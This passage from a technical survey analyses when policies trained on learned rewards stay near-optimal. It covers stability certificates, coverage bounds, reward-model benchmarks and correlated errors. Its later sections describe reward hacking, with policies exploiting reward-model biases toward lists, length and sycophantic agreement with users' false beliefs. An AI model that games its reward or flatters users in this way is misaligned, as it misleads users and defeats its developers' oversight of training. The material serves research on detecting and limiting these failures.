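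Regan and Boutilier used this idea to choose which questions to ask a simulated user, such as "is this reward at least b?". They multiplied the uncertainty about each reward by how often the current policy, or its worst-case rival, would collect it, and asked about the reward with the largest product. On random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, fewer than 100 questions on average were enough to find a policy and prove it optimal, while the total width of the intervals for the 50 unknown rewards was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

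Another task was to allocate computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which on average covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

These results suggest that a policy can be provably good while most of the reward remains poorly known. But the simulated user answered every question correctly, and the tasks were small enough to list every reward. Developers of a language model can't ask about every possible output, and they would have to find the worst-case rival before asking about its outputs.

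### Action gaps

Much of the recent theory uses a simpler quantity, the *action gap*, which is the difference in return between the best and second-best actions in a state when the policy acts optimally afterwards. For an optimal policy with no ties, the gap is the smallest |A(s, a)| among the suboptimal actions in that state.

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) shows that if the estimated returns of actions are wrong by at most δ, the best action cannot change in any state where the gap exceeds 2δ. For errors in rewards, *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard result that changing every reward by at most ε changes the optimal return of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). Together, these results guarantee that the policy stays optimal if every gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ).

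This test is exact in the two-state task, where 0.32 exceeds 20ε whenever ε is below 0.016, the true radius. At the fork with γ = 0.99, it allows only errors below 0.0015, a hundredth of the true radius. The conversion assumes that a deviation changes every later visit, so the test is too strict when the paths rejoin. Dividing each advantage by its own change in visits avoids this, but requires the transition probabilities as well as the gaps.

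Many theorems rely on positive gaps. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) considers tasks that change gradually. If every state has a unique best action and the gaps have a positive lower bound, the optimal policy stays the same under all sufficiently small changes. The proof uses continuity, so it does not show how small the changes must be. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) studies an algorithm that learns the return of each action by trial and error. It proves that a seemingly technical smoothness condition used in the analysis forces every state to have a unique optimal action, so in a finite task the smallest gap is positive.

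#### Ties

Xu argues that language models often have several actions tied for best because many chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer. When two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. Xu uses this to explain several observed failures, such as models finding an answer by a shortcut and then inventing a justification.

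The mathematics is right, but a jump in behaviour does not necessarily cause a jump in regret. If every reward is within ε of the specified one, the worst-case regret near a tie is still at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whichever of the tied policies training finds. Xu's example of invented justifications involves a larger error. A reward for the final answer alone scores honest reasoning and a shortcut equally. If the designers care about the difference, the reward error is as large as the value they place on it, and no small-perturbation theorem covers it. The tie explains why training might settle on the shortcut, but how bad that is depends on the size of the omitted reward.

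Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness (*entropy regularisation*) makes the policy change gradually with the reward. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the policy at the fork would go left with odds of e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20 to 1. As errors reduce left's lead to zero, the odds fall smoothly to even. But even without errors, the policy goes right about 5% of the time, losing about 0.014 of learned reward on average.

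#### When small gaps are unavoidable

A large task will usually have some near-ties, so the smallest gap is not a useful measure. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) instead uses a margin condition, which limits how often small gaps occur. For a single decision, if the estimated returns are wrong by at most δ, the choice can change only where the gap is at most 2δ, and the loss there is at most 2δ. If the share of states with a gap below u is at most u, the average loss is at most 2δ · 2δ. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the condition. The condition limits average loss, so it helps only if the policy does not visit the near-tied states unusually often.

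With continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, there is usually no gap, because a slightly different angle has almost the same return. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with a growth condition, which requires the loss to be at least a constant times some power of the distance from the best action. Under this condition, a small reward error can move the best angle only slightly.

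Randomised policies raise a similar difficulty. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that mixing a little of a worse policy into an optimal one gives a suboptimal policy whose return is arbitrarily close to optimal, so it defines the gap as the smallest loss of any suboptimal policy on a finite list. A policy on the list with regret provably below this gap must have zero regret. But this gap depends on the true environment, and for a learned reward it would depend on R*, which the developer does not know. The stability radius uses only R̂. Mixing also does not reduce the radius, because it shrinks the lead and the change in visits in the same proportion.

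### Which measure of change suits rewards

The theory of stable instances mostly uses multiplicative changes, which suit rewards badly. Multiplying a learned reward of zero can never turn it into a penalty. The tolerance also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary.

In the two-state task, if each reward can be wrong by a factor of up to κ in either direction, staying remains optimal as long as 10/κ exceeds 9.68κ, which allows κ up to about 1.016. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return of every policy by 10, so the differences between policies don't change. The rewards become 0 for staying, −0.5 for leaving and 0.02 in state 1. Multiplying the zero reward by any factor leaves it at zero, so leaving becomes better only if 0.18κ exceeds 0.5/κ, and κ can now be as large as about 1.67. Staying therefore appears to remain optimal under errors of up to 1.6%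 or up to 67%, depending on where the reward scale places zero.

Additive errors do not have this problem, but a limit of ε on every error also excludes some large errors that do no harm, and a constant added to every reward is only the simplest of them. Choose any function f of the state, and add to each reward R(s, a) the amount

f(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′).

This changes the return of every policy by the same amount, the average of f over the starting states, because visits satisfy the balance conditions. A certificate can allow for errors of this form, however large, without weakening its guarantee.

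Karwowski and colleagues first remove these harmless differences by projecting each reward R onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The projection, written MR, deletes every component of R that has the same effect on all policies. The *projected angle* between R̂ and R* is the angle between MR̂ and MR*. It does not depend on the zero point or scale of either reward, and it belongs to the STARC family of distances described earlier.

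Their Theorem 1 gives a stability test for a pair of policies. Let policy B have a higher learned return than policy A. Some reward within an angle θ of the learned reward ranks A above B exactly when

(ηB − ηA)·R̂ / ‖ηB − ηA‖₂ < sin θ · ‖MR̂‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. So B is safe from A if its lead per unit of distance between the two policies is at least sin θ · ‖MR̂‖₂. The reason is geometric. B is ahead as long as the reward makes an angle of at most 90° with the direction from A to B. If the learned reward makes an angle φ with that direction, it can turn by 90° − φ before the lead disappears. (The paper states the theorem for θ up to 180°, but the equivalence holds only up to 90°, since the sine falls again after that.) Karwowski and colleagues build a rule for stopping training early on this test.

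The two-state task is too simple to illustrate intermediate angles because its occupancy measures all lie on one line. Unless the two policies tie under R*, the angle is 0° if R* also favours staying and 180° if it favours leaving. A single choice among three summaries, with learned scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, is a better example. The projection subtracts the average and leaves 0.3, 0 and −0.3, a vector of length 0.424. The first summary leads the second by 0.3, and dividing this by √2, the distance between the two policies, gives 0.212. This is half the vector's length, and the sine of 30° is one half, so the first summary stays ahead of the second for any specified reward within 30° of the learned one. Against the third summary, the limit is 90°.

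Testing single actions is enough to certify a policy against all rivals, by the same argument as for the additive radius, except that the change in visits is measured differently. The angle also bounds regret if R* has a known projected length m. When the actual angle θ exceeds a rival's limit ψ, the rival's lead is at most ‖η′ − η‖₂ · m · sin(θ − ψ). In the example, with m = 0.424 and θ = 45°, the regret is at most 0.6 · sin 15°, or about 0.16.

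For a language model, however, the angle may have to be tiny to guarantee that the best output stays the best. Suppose that a post has a million possible summaries, whose learned scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that the best one leads the next by 1. The projected reward has a length of 1,000, so the best summary is guaranteed to remain the best only if the angle is below about 0.04°. The additive radius is 0.5 however many summaries there are. A limit on the angle restricts only the total squared error, which in the worst case falls entirely on one or two summaries. At an angle of 1°, a single summary could be mis-scored by about 17 while all the others are almost exactly right. Scoring a random sample of summaries by the specified reward would give a good estimate of the angle in most cases, but it would almost certainly miss that one summary.

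## What must be assumed to reach the specified reward

A certificate may show that a policy's worst-case regret is zero, but this does not yet prove that the policy is optimal for the specified reward R*. The full argument has four premises:

1. The policy is optimal for the learned reward R̂, or its return under R̂ falls short of the best by a known amount δ.
2. Its worst-case regret over the error set is at most B.
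3. The true reward error, R* − R̂, belongs to the error set.
4. The calculation uses the right transition probabilities.

The certificate proves the bound B. On tasks small enough to solve exactly, the same calculation also gives δ. Calculations from the learned reward R̂ cannot show that the error set contains the true reward error or that the transition probabilities are right, so both assumptions need outside evidence.

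The nearest existing application is probably Lang and colleagues' work on image labelling, where data determined part of the objective. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of research on when learned rewards can be trusted, lists no paper on Bilu–Linial stability or certified algorithms, though its list is not exhaustive. One of its open questions is how best to optimise a reward known to be within some distance of the ideal one. That question also assumes the third premise.

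### When training stops short

Suppose that the certificate covers the exact optimum for R̂, with occupancy measure η̂, but training produced a different policy η whose return under R̂ is lower by δ. The regret of η is the regret of η̂ plus the difference between their returns under R*, so

regret of η ≤ B + (η̂ − η)·R* = B + δ + (η̂ − η)·Δ.

Adding δ, the trained policy's shortfall in learned reward, to the certified bound B is not enough to bound its true regret. The reward errors can also differ between the trained policy and the one that is optimal for the learned reward. For example, suppose two outputs have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, each accurate to within 0.05. The first output is optimal for every allowed error, so B = 0. A policy that always produces the second has δ = 0.1. If the true rewards are 1.05 and 0.85, that policy's regret is 0.2, while B + δ is only 0.1.

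It is better to compute the worst-case regret of the trained policy itself, which makes the first premise unnecessary. This is difficult for a language model because nobody knows the highest score that any text could get.

The shortfall may be large even when the reward model ranks outputs perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards outputs with higher rewards. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own outputs differ. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In one experiment, they shrank the gaps between a perfect reward model's scores without changing their order.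 A language model improved more slowly when trained on these scores than when trained with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its own outputs correctly.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

When a language model writes a single answer, the transition probabilities are known exactly, because each new word is just added to the text. They are unknown when a user replies or the policy operates a computer.

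Small errors in these probabilities can matter more than errors in the reward. At the fork with γ = 0.99, going left leads by 0.3, and both roads should lead to a state where the remaining rewards are worth 59.4. Suppose that the left road actually leads to a dead end, with no further reward, 1% of the time. Going left then loses about 0.59 on average, so going right is better by about 0.29, even though every reward in the calculation was correct.

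### Average error and worst-case error

The hardest premise to support is that the true reward error belongs to the error set. Developers usually test a reward model on outputs chosen beforehand, measuring its average error or how often it ranks two outputs correctly. But a certificate requires a limit on the error for every output a competing policy might produce.

Suppose one output makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 1. The reward model scores every other output correctly, and the highest reward among them is 0.9. The average error is 0.001. Two outputs drawn at random include the bad one about 0.2% of the time, so the ranking accuracy is at least 99.8%. A test on 1,000 random outputs has a 37% chance of missing the bad output. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always produces it, and has a regret of 0.9.

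If a developer treated the average error as a limit on every error, the true reward error would be outside the error set, and the certificate would wrongly indicate that this policy has almost no regret. To include the true error, the set would have to allow errors as large as 1. The general bound 2ε would then be 2, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Developers can test part of the premise after training. For a policy that is optimal for R̂, the regret is at most η′·Δ − η·Δ, where η′ is the best policy under R*. The term −η·Δ is how much R̂ overrates the trained policy, which developers can estimate by sampling the policy's outputs and judging them by the specified standard. In the example above, a single sample would reveal the problem.

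*SeekJudge (2026)* reports such a comparison for agents that operate computer applications. During training, each attempt received one verdict from a reward model and another from a rule-based check. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to the reward model CUAJudge rose by 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based pass rate. The difference was 4.2 points with SeekJudge, the paper's own reward model, and 2.9 points with OS-Themis. Each figure is an average over three applications.

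The other term, η′·Δ, is large when R̂ underrates what the best policy would do. It is harder to test because training on R̂ discourages outputs that R̂ scores low. Sampling the trained policy therefore cannot show whether R̂ marked down the behaviour of a much better policy. OS-Themis shows that underrating can be substantial. At the end of training, its pass rate was still 13.9 points below that of the rule-based check.

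### Coverage

Average error does give a guarantee if the policies stay close enough to the data. Let D(y) be the probability of output y in the data, π(y) its probability under the trained policy, and π′(y) its probability under the best policy. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio between how often a policy produces an output and how often that output occurs in the data. Suppose that C is large enough for both π and π′. If π is optimal for R̂, then

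regret ≤ Σ π′(y)|Δ(y)| + Σ π(y)|Δ(y)| ≤ 2C Σ D(y)|Δ(y)|.

The first step is the earlier bound on regret, with each error replaced by its absolute value. The second step holds because neither policy produces any output more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, where C is the coverage coefficient. The regret is therefore at most 2C times the average absolute error on the data. When the policy collects rewards at every step, D is a distribution over states and actions, and the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

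The factor of two is unnecessary. The difference π′(y) − π(y) lies between −π(y) and π′(y), so its absolute value is at most C · D(y). In the example with the bad output, C is 1,000 if the best output is at least as common in the data as the bad one. The bound is then 1,000 · 0.001 = 1, close to the actual regret of 0.9.

Now suppose the best output makes up at least 10% of the data and training considers only policies with a ratio of at most 10. The policy can then produce the bad output at most 1% of the time. It produces the best output otherwise, so its regret is 0.009, and the bound is 0.01.

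*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling (2026)* describes a limit on this ratio for every candidate policy as a standard assumption in the theory. This assumption is demanding for language models. If each of the 40 words in a summary has a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in a trillion. A policy that always writes that summary has a coverage coefficient of about a trillion, and no realistic average error is small enough to offset that.

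A cleverer method cannot avoid the dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on a base model's outputs. They also replace the largest ratio with an average over the outputs of the policy that they want to match. For any method of choosing an output, and any such coverage of at least 16 that some policy reaches, they prove that there is a case where the regret is at least

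¼ √(coverage × mean squared error).

This is 0.25 when the mean squared error is 0.0001 (a typical error of 0.01) and the coverage is 10,000. A certificate that assumes only this mean squared error and coverage therefore cannot, in general, guarantee much less than 0.25.

Huang and colleagues also analyse *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It produces any given output at most N times as often as the base model does, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. A larger N makes the sample more likely to include a good output, but the reward-error term in their regret bound grows with √N. In the example, best-of-16 returns the bad output 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

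More data can reduce the average error, but poor coverage raises the amount needed. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF (2025)*, the number of comparisons sufficient to guarantee a nearly optimal policy is proportional to a coverage coefficient.

Most of this theory takes the accuracy of the reward model as given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) examines when data alone are enough to choose a good answer. It assumes that every answer is either good or bad, and that the base model has at least some minimum chance of giving a good one. If that chance is 10%, then 44 samples include a good answer 99% of the time. The program must learn from labelled examples how to identify a good answer among them.

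They prove that this is possible exactly when the class of candidate rewards has a finite *alignment dimension*. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which some reward in the class fits the labels, no matter which answer in each pair is labeled good and which bad. If the class can fit every such labeling for any number of pairs, no amount of data is enough. Their theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, but it assumes nothing about the reward model's error. It guarantees a good choice only among samples from the base model that supplied the training data.

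### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for reward models measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of answers. RewardBench, one of the first, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough (2026)* explains that RM-Bench adds harder pairs, which test whether a reward model detects subtle errors and whether it favors answers for their polished style.

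*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct and three incorrect answers for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A subset of 102 prompts comes closer to a test of stability. These prompts have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the benchmark checks whether the gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. This check covers only the answers listed in the benchmark.

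These scores predict how well a reward model works for best-of-16 sampling better than they predict how well it works for training a policy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results on other tasks. They also trained a language model with 17 of these reward models, using PPO, a policy gradient method. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave much worse results, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

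Coverage may explain part of this contrast. Best-of-16 sampling can make an output at most 16 times as common as before, while reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

Two reward models with almost the same scores can also produce very different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models whose scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily during training with both, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse more often gave the wrong reason for a correct verdict, for example by preferring a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points. Across the reward models they tested, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was only 0.22 to 0.38. It was 0.92 to 0.96 when they counted only correct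 verdicts with the right reasons. They tested only a handful of reward models, including their own, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A more accurate reward model sometimes produces a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than verdict-only judges. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges were rated higher. The ratings came from another learned verdict-only judge with similar training, which may have shared some of those judges' preferences. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

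*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* reports a case that fits Razin and colleagues' theory. An 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in each group sampled during training. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the answers better and led to the best policy.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which outputs it is tested on. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on an existing dataset. It correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. They trained another only on the policy's outputs, and it correctly ranked 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. The first model would look better in a test on the existing dataset, although the second is more accurate on the outputs that training starts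 from.

Benchmarks designed for a particular use may better predict the quality of trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment (2025)* compared 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)* also reports that its scores track policy quality better than those of other benchmarks.

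Even a perfect correlation would only help developers choose between reward models. It would not limit the errors of the one they chose.

### What preference data leave undetermined

Some reward errors would remain even with unlimited data. For example, comparisons cannot determine the separate constant added to the reward for each prompt. This error is harmless as long as the policy cannot influence which prompt it receives.

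In a conversation, however, each answer affects the next prompt, so a constant for each prompt acts as a bonus for steering the user towards certain topics. The two-state task shows how this can change the best policy. Staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9.68. Labellers who compare only the immediate rewards of actions within the same state cannot reveal that every reward in state 1 should be 0.1 higher. With that correction, leaving is worth 0.5 + 9 · 1.12 = 10.58 and becomes the better choice. Comparisons between whole sequences of actions could reveal the error, because the missing amount would appear in their total rewards.

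The harmless changes to the reward are those that preserve the order of all policies. Examples are multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the state-dependent terms that Karwowski and colleagues remove with their projection.

Missing comparisons can leave more serious gaps. Suppose labellers compare short summaries only with short ones, and long summaries only with long ones. Adding any constant to the scores of all long summaries fits the data equally well, but it can change whether the highest-scoring summary is short or long. The reward model will still score both groups, but the difference between them will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

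Labellers who never make mistakes would cause a different problem, because their choices would reveal only the order of the outputs. The order is enough for a policy that picks a single output, but not for one whose actions have uncertain results. For example, a gamble with even odds of 0 and 10 is worth 5 on average, which is better than a certain 4. If the learned reward is the square root of the true one, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the gamble is worth about 1.6 and the certain outcome 2.

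Stiennon and colleagues used a model of comparisons that recovers the sizes of reward differences from how often labellers disagree. This works only if the labellers' mistakes follow the assumed formula. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that every method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about human psychology, which we should not expect to be exactly right.

An error set must include the harmful changes that the data do not rule out. In the example of short and long summaries, it must include every plausible difference in reward between the two groups. If that range is wide, the worst-case regret will be large, and the developers learn that they need to compare short summaries with long ones.

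### Rewards that are safe to increase without limit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *unhackable* if no change of policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. If the learned reward R̂ and the specified reward R* were unhackable, any policy change that increased the return under R̂ would leave the return under R* at least as high as before.

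In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the learned reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or does not, the two rewards are unhackable because the kitchen is never worth more than a counted room. If the learned reward counts only the attic, it is higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is lower.

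Even the first case fails if randomised policies are allowed. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a learned return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while one that cleans only the kitchen has a learned return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the learned return and lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies in any finite Markov decision process, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

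This happens because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If the projected rewards point in different directions, some change in the occupancy measure increases one return and decreases the other. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, its occupancy measure can shift slightly in any direction the balance conditions allow, including this one. The result also applies to the set of all policies that are nearly optimal for R̂, so good training does not avoid the problem. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, non-trivial unhackable pairs exist if at least two policies have different occupancy measures.

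Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low learned return and a high true return even if training is very unlikely to find them. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* instead starts from a learned reward that is correlated with the true one under a base policy. In its account, the danger is that optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the true return lower than under the base policy.

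The theorem rules out an imperfect learned reward that is always safe to increase, but a certificate is still possible because it only has to show that one policy has low regret. For example, three summaries might have learned rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and true rewards of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.25. A policy that chooses the first 45% of the time and the third 55% of the time has a learned return of 0.47 and a true return of about 0.50. Switching from this policy to always choosing the second summary raises the learned return to 0.5 but lowers the true return to 0.45, so the rewards are hackable. The first summary is still the best under both rewards. Every error is at most 0.05, which is below the stability radius of 0.15, so a certificate can prove that the first summary is optimal without using the true rewards themselves.

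## Why reward errors are not random noise

Suppose each weight in the four-item example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Plan A leads plan B by 1, and only items 2 and 3 affect the comparison. The error in the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 · √2, or about 0.71, so B is actually better about 8% of the time. If reward errors behaved like this, developers could often accept risks that a worst-case certificate has to rule out.

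Choosing the highest score makes even independent errors more serious. If 1,000 equally good outputs have scores that are right on average, the highest-scoring output has the largest positive error, which averages about 3.2 standard deviations. Choosing it loses no quality, because the outputs are equally good. If quality also varies, with the same standard deviation as the error, the best output is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The highest score is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, half from quality and half from error, so choosing that output loses about 0.95 standard deviations of quality.

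This loss grows slowly with the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a program that picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Apart from any constant common to all the scores, the top score is then too high by at most σ√(2 ln K) on average, and the expected loss compared with the best candidate is at most twice that. For a trillion candidates, the expected loss is at most about 15σ, or about 0.15 if σ = 0.01.

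Independent errors also can't explain why, when Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarisation policy too hard against a learned reward, that reward became anti-correlated with human preference. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance between the learned and true rewards equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative. So the errors must have depended on properties of the summaries.

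### Features missing from the learned reward

The simplest dependence arises when the learned reward leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content-recommendation website for which advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being matter equally. Its reward measures only revenue and engagement. Because attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

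For example, suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the site starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a true total of 17.6. As training raises revenue and engagement together, the true total climbs to 20, where all four amounts are 5. But the learned reward is only 10 at that point and can still grow, so training continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The true total is then 14.1.

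The reward error is the sum of the two amounts that the learned reward leaves out. It falls from 10 at the best point to 0 at the end, because training moves resources away from whatever the learned reward omits. The learned reward rises by only 4.1 between those points, so the final regret is 10 − 4.1 = 5.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimisation converges, every missing attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise something that the reward measures. They also show that the final utility falls below any chosen level if a missing attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states that reach any given utility always form a closed and bounded set. Both results depend on competition for a shared resource, so a missing attribute that uses none of that resource may keep its value.

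### Biases of the human judges

A reward model can also learn labeller preferences that the designers do not want, or patterns that merely accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several widely used reward models. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

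To separate these features from quality, the researchers rewrote answers to change mainly one feature and asked three people to judge each pair. Across five features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness they conflicted more than half the time. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices on these pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. This is likely because lists and technical language often come with better answers in ordinary data, so the reward model learns to score the style itself highly.

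Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training enlarges a labeller bias. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries.) They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In their model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR̂) and rescales, where β is the strength of optimisation. Let p be the original probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of e^(βR̂) among agreeing and correcting answers. Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

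p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Suppose that labellers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time and that the reward model learns this exactly. By the sigmoid formula, agreeing answers score 0.2 higher. If p is 50%, β is 10 and nothing else affects the scores, the trained policy agrees with the false belief about 88% of the time.

Because the reward depends on the average log-odds, a few comparisons in which labellers overwhelmingly favour the correction can outweigh many in which they mildly favour agreement. The reward can therefore be higher for the correction even when most labellers prefer agreement.

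Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement on these prompts and less on the others. The average scores on a fixed set of answers therefore predicted whether optimisation would increase or decrease agreement, which would not happen if the reward errors were independent noise.

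### Errors shared by similar outputs

A reward model turns each output y into a long vector h(y) and typically computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries, w·h(y). Suppose a unit vector p in this space tracks how much an answer hedges. If w puts unwanted weight on p, it adds (w·p)(p·h(y)) to every score. The single number w·p then affects the score of every hedged answer to every prompt.

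Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such directions in five reward models. They computed the hedging direction as the difference between the average vectors of hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Adding a phrase of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and removing the hedging direction from the vectors reduced this bias in every model. The same method worked well for biases about length and the position of an answer, but not for sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models, so those errors have a more complicated form.

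Even the sign of a bias can be hard to predict. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long-winded correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised such answers.

On a single prompt, shared errors inflate the top score less than independent errors do. If 1,000 equally good answers fall into ten groups, and all the answers in a group share one error, the top score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3.2, because there are only ten errors to choose from. But a policy answers thousands of different prompts. If errors were independent, learning which answer has an inflated score on one prompt would not help on the next, whereas if the reward model overrates lists, the policy can raise its scores across prompts by writing lists.

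### Errors shared by separate reward models

If reward models made independent mistakes, developers could train several and average their scores. Let J models have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging ten models reduces the variance from σ² to 0.1σ² when ρ = 0, but only to 0.46σ² when ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.4, no number of models reduces it below 0.4σ².

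Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested averaging the scores of several reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and turned each one into five reward models per task. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs ranked a different output first out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant. In best-of-N sampling for summaries with the largest of these models, outputs selected using a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different ones.

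The average still had the faults that all its members shared. After training against it, the assistant used lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure when several language models judge solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the combined reward kept rising. In theory, too, a larger ensemble removes only the errors that differ between its members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that suits their biased average.

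Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Each question had also been answered by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these questions are ambiguous, but differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall relative to independent judges.

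Better models may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. However, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in bias between reward models trained on the same preferences to their base language models. Using reward models with different base models can therefore expose some errors, but not those that come from the shared preference data.

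Developers also cannot detect a shared error by checking where the models disagree, as Afrin and Shihab prove. If we take any function of the outputs whose average is zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every model's error, the shared error changes but all the scores and disagreements stay the same. Someone has to judge outputs by an outside standard to tell the two cases apart.

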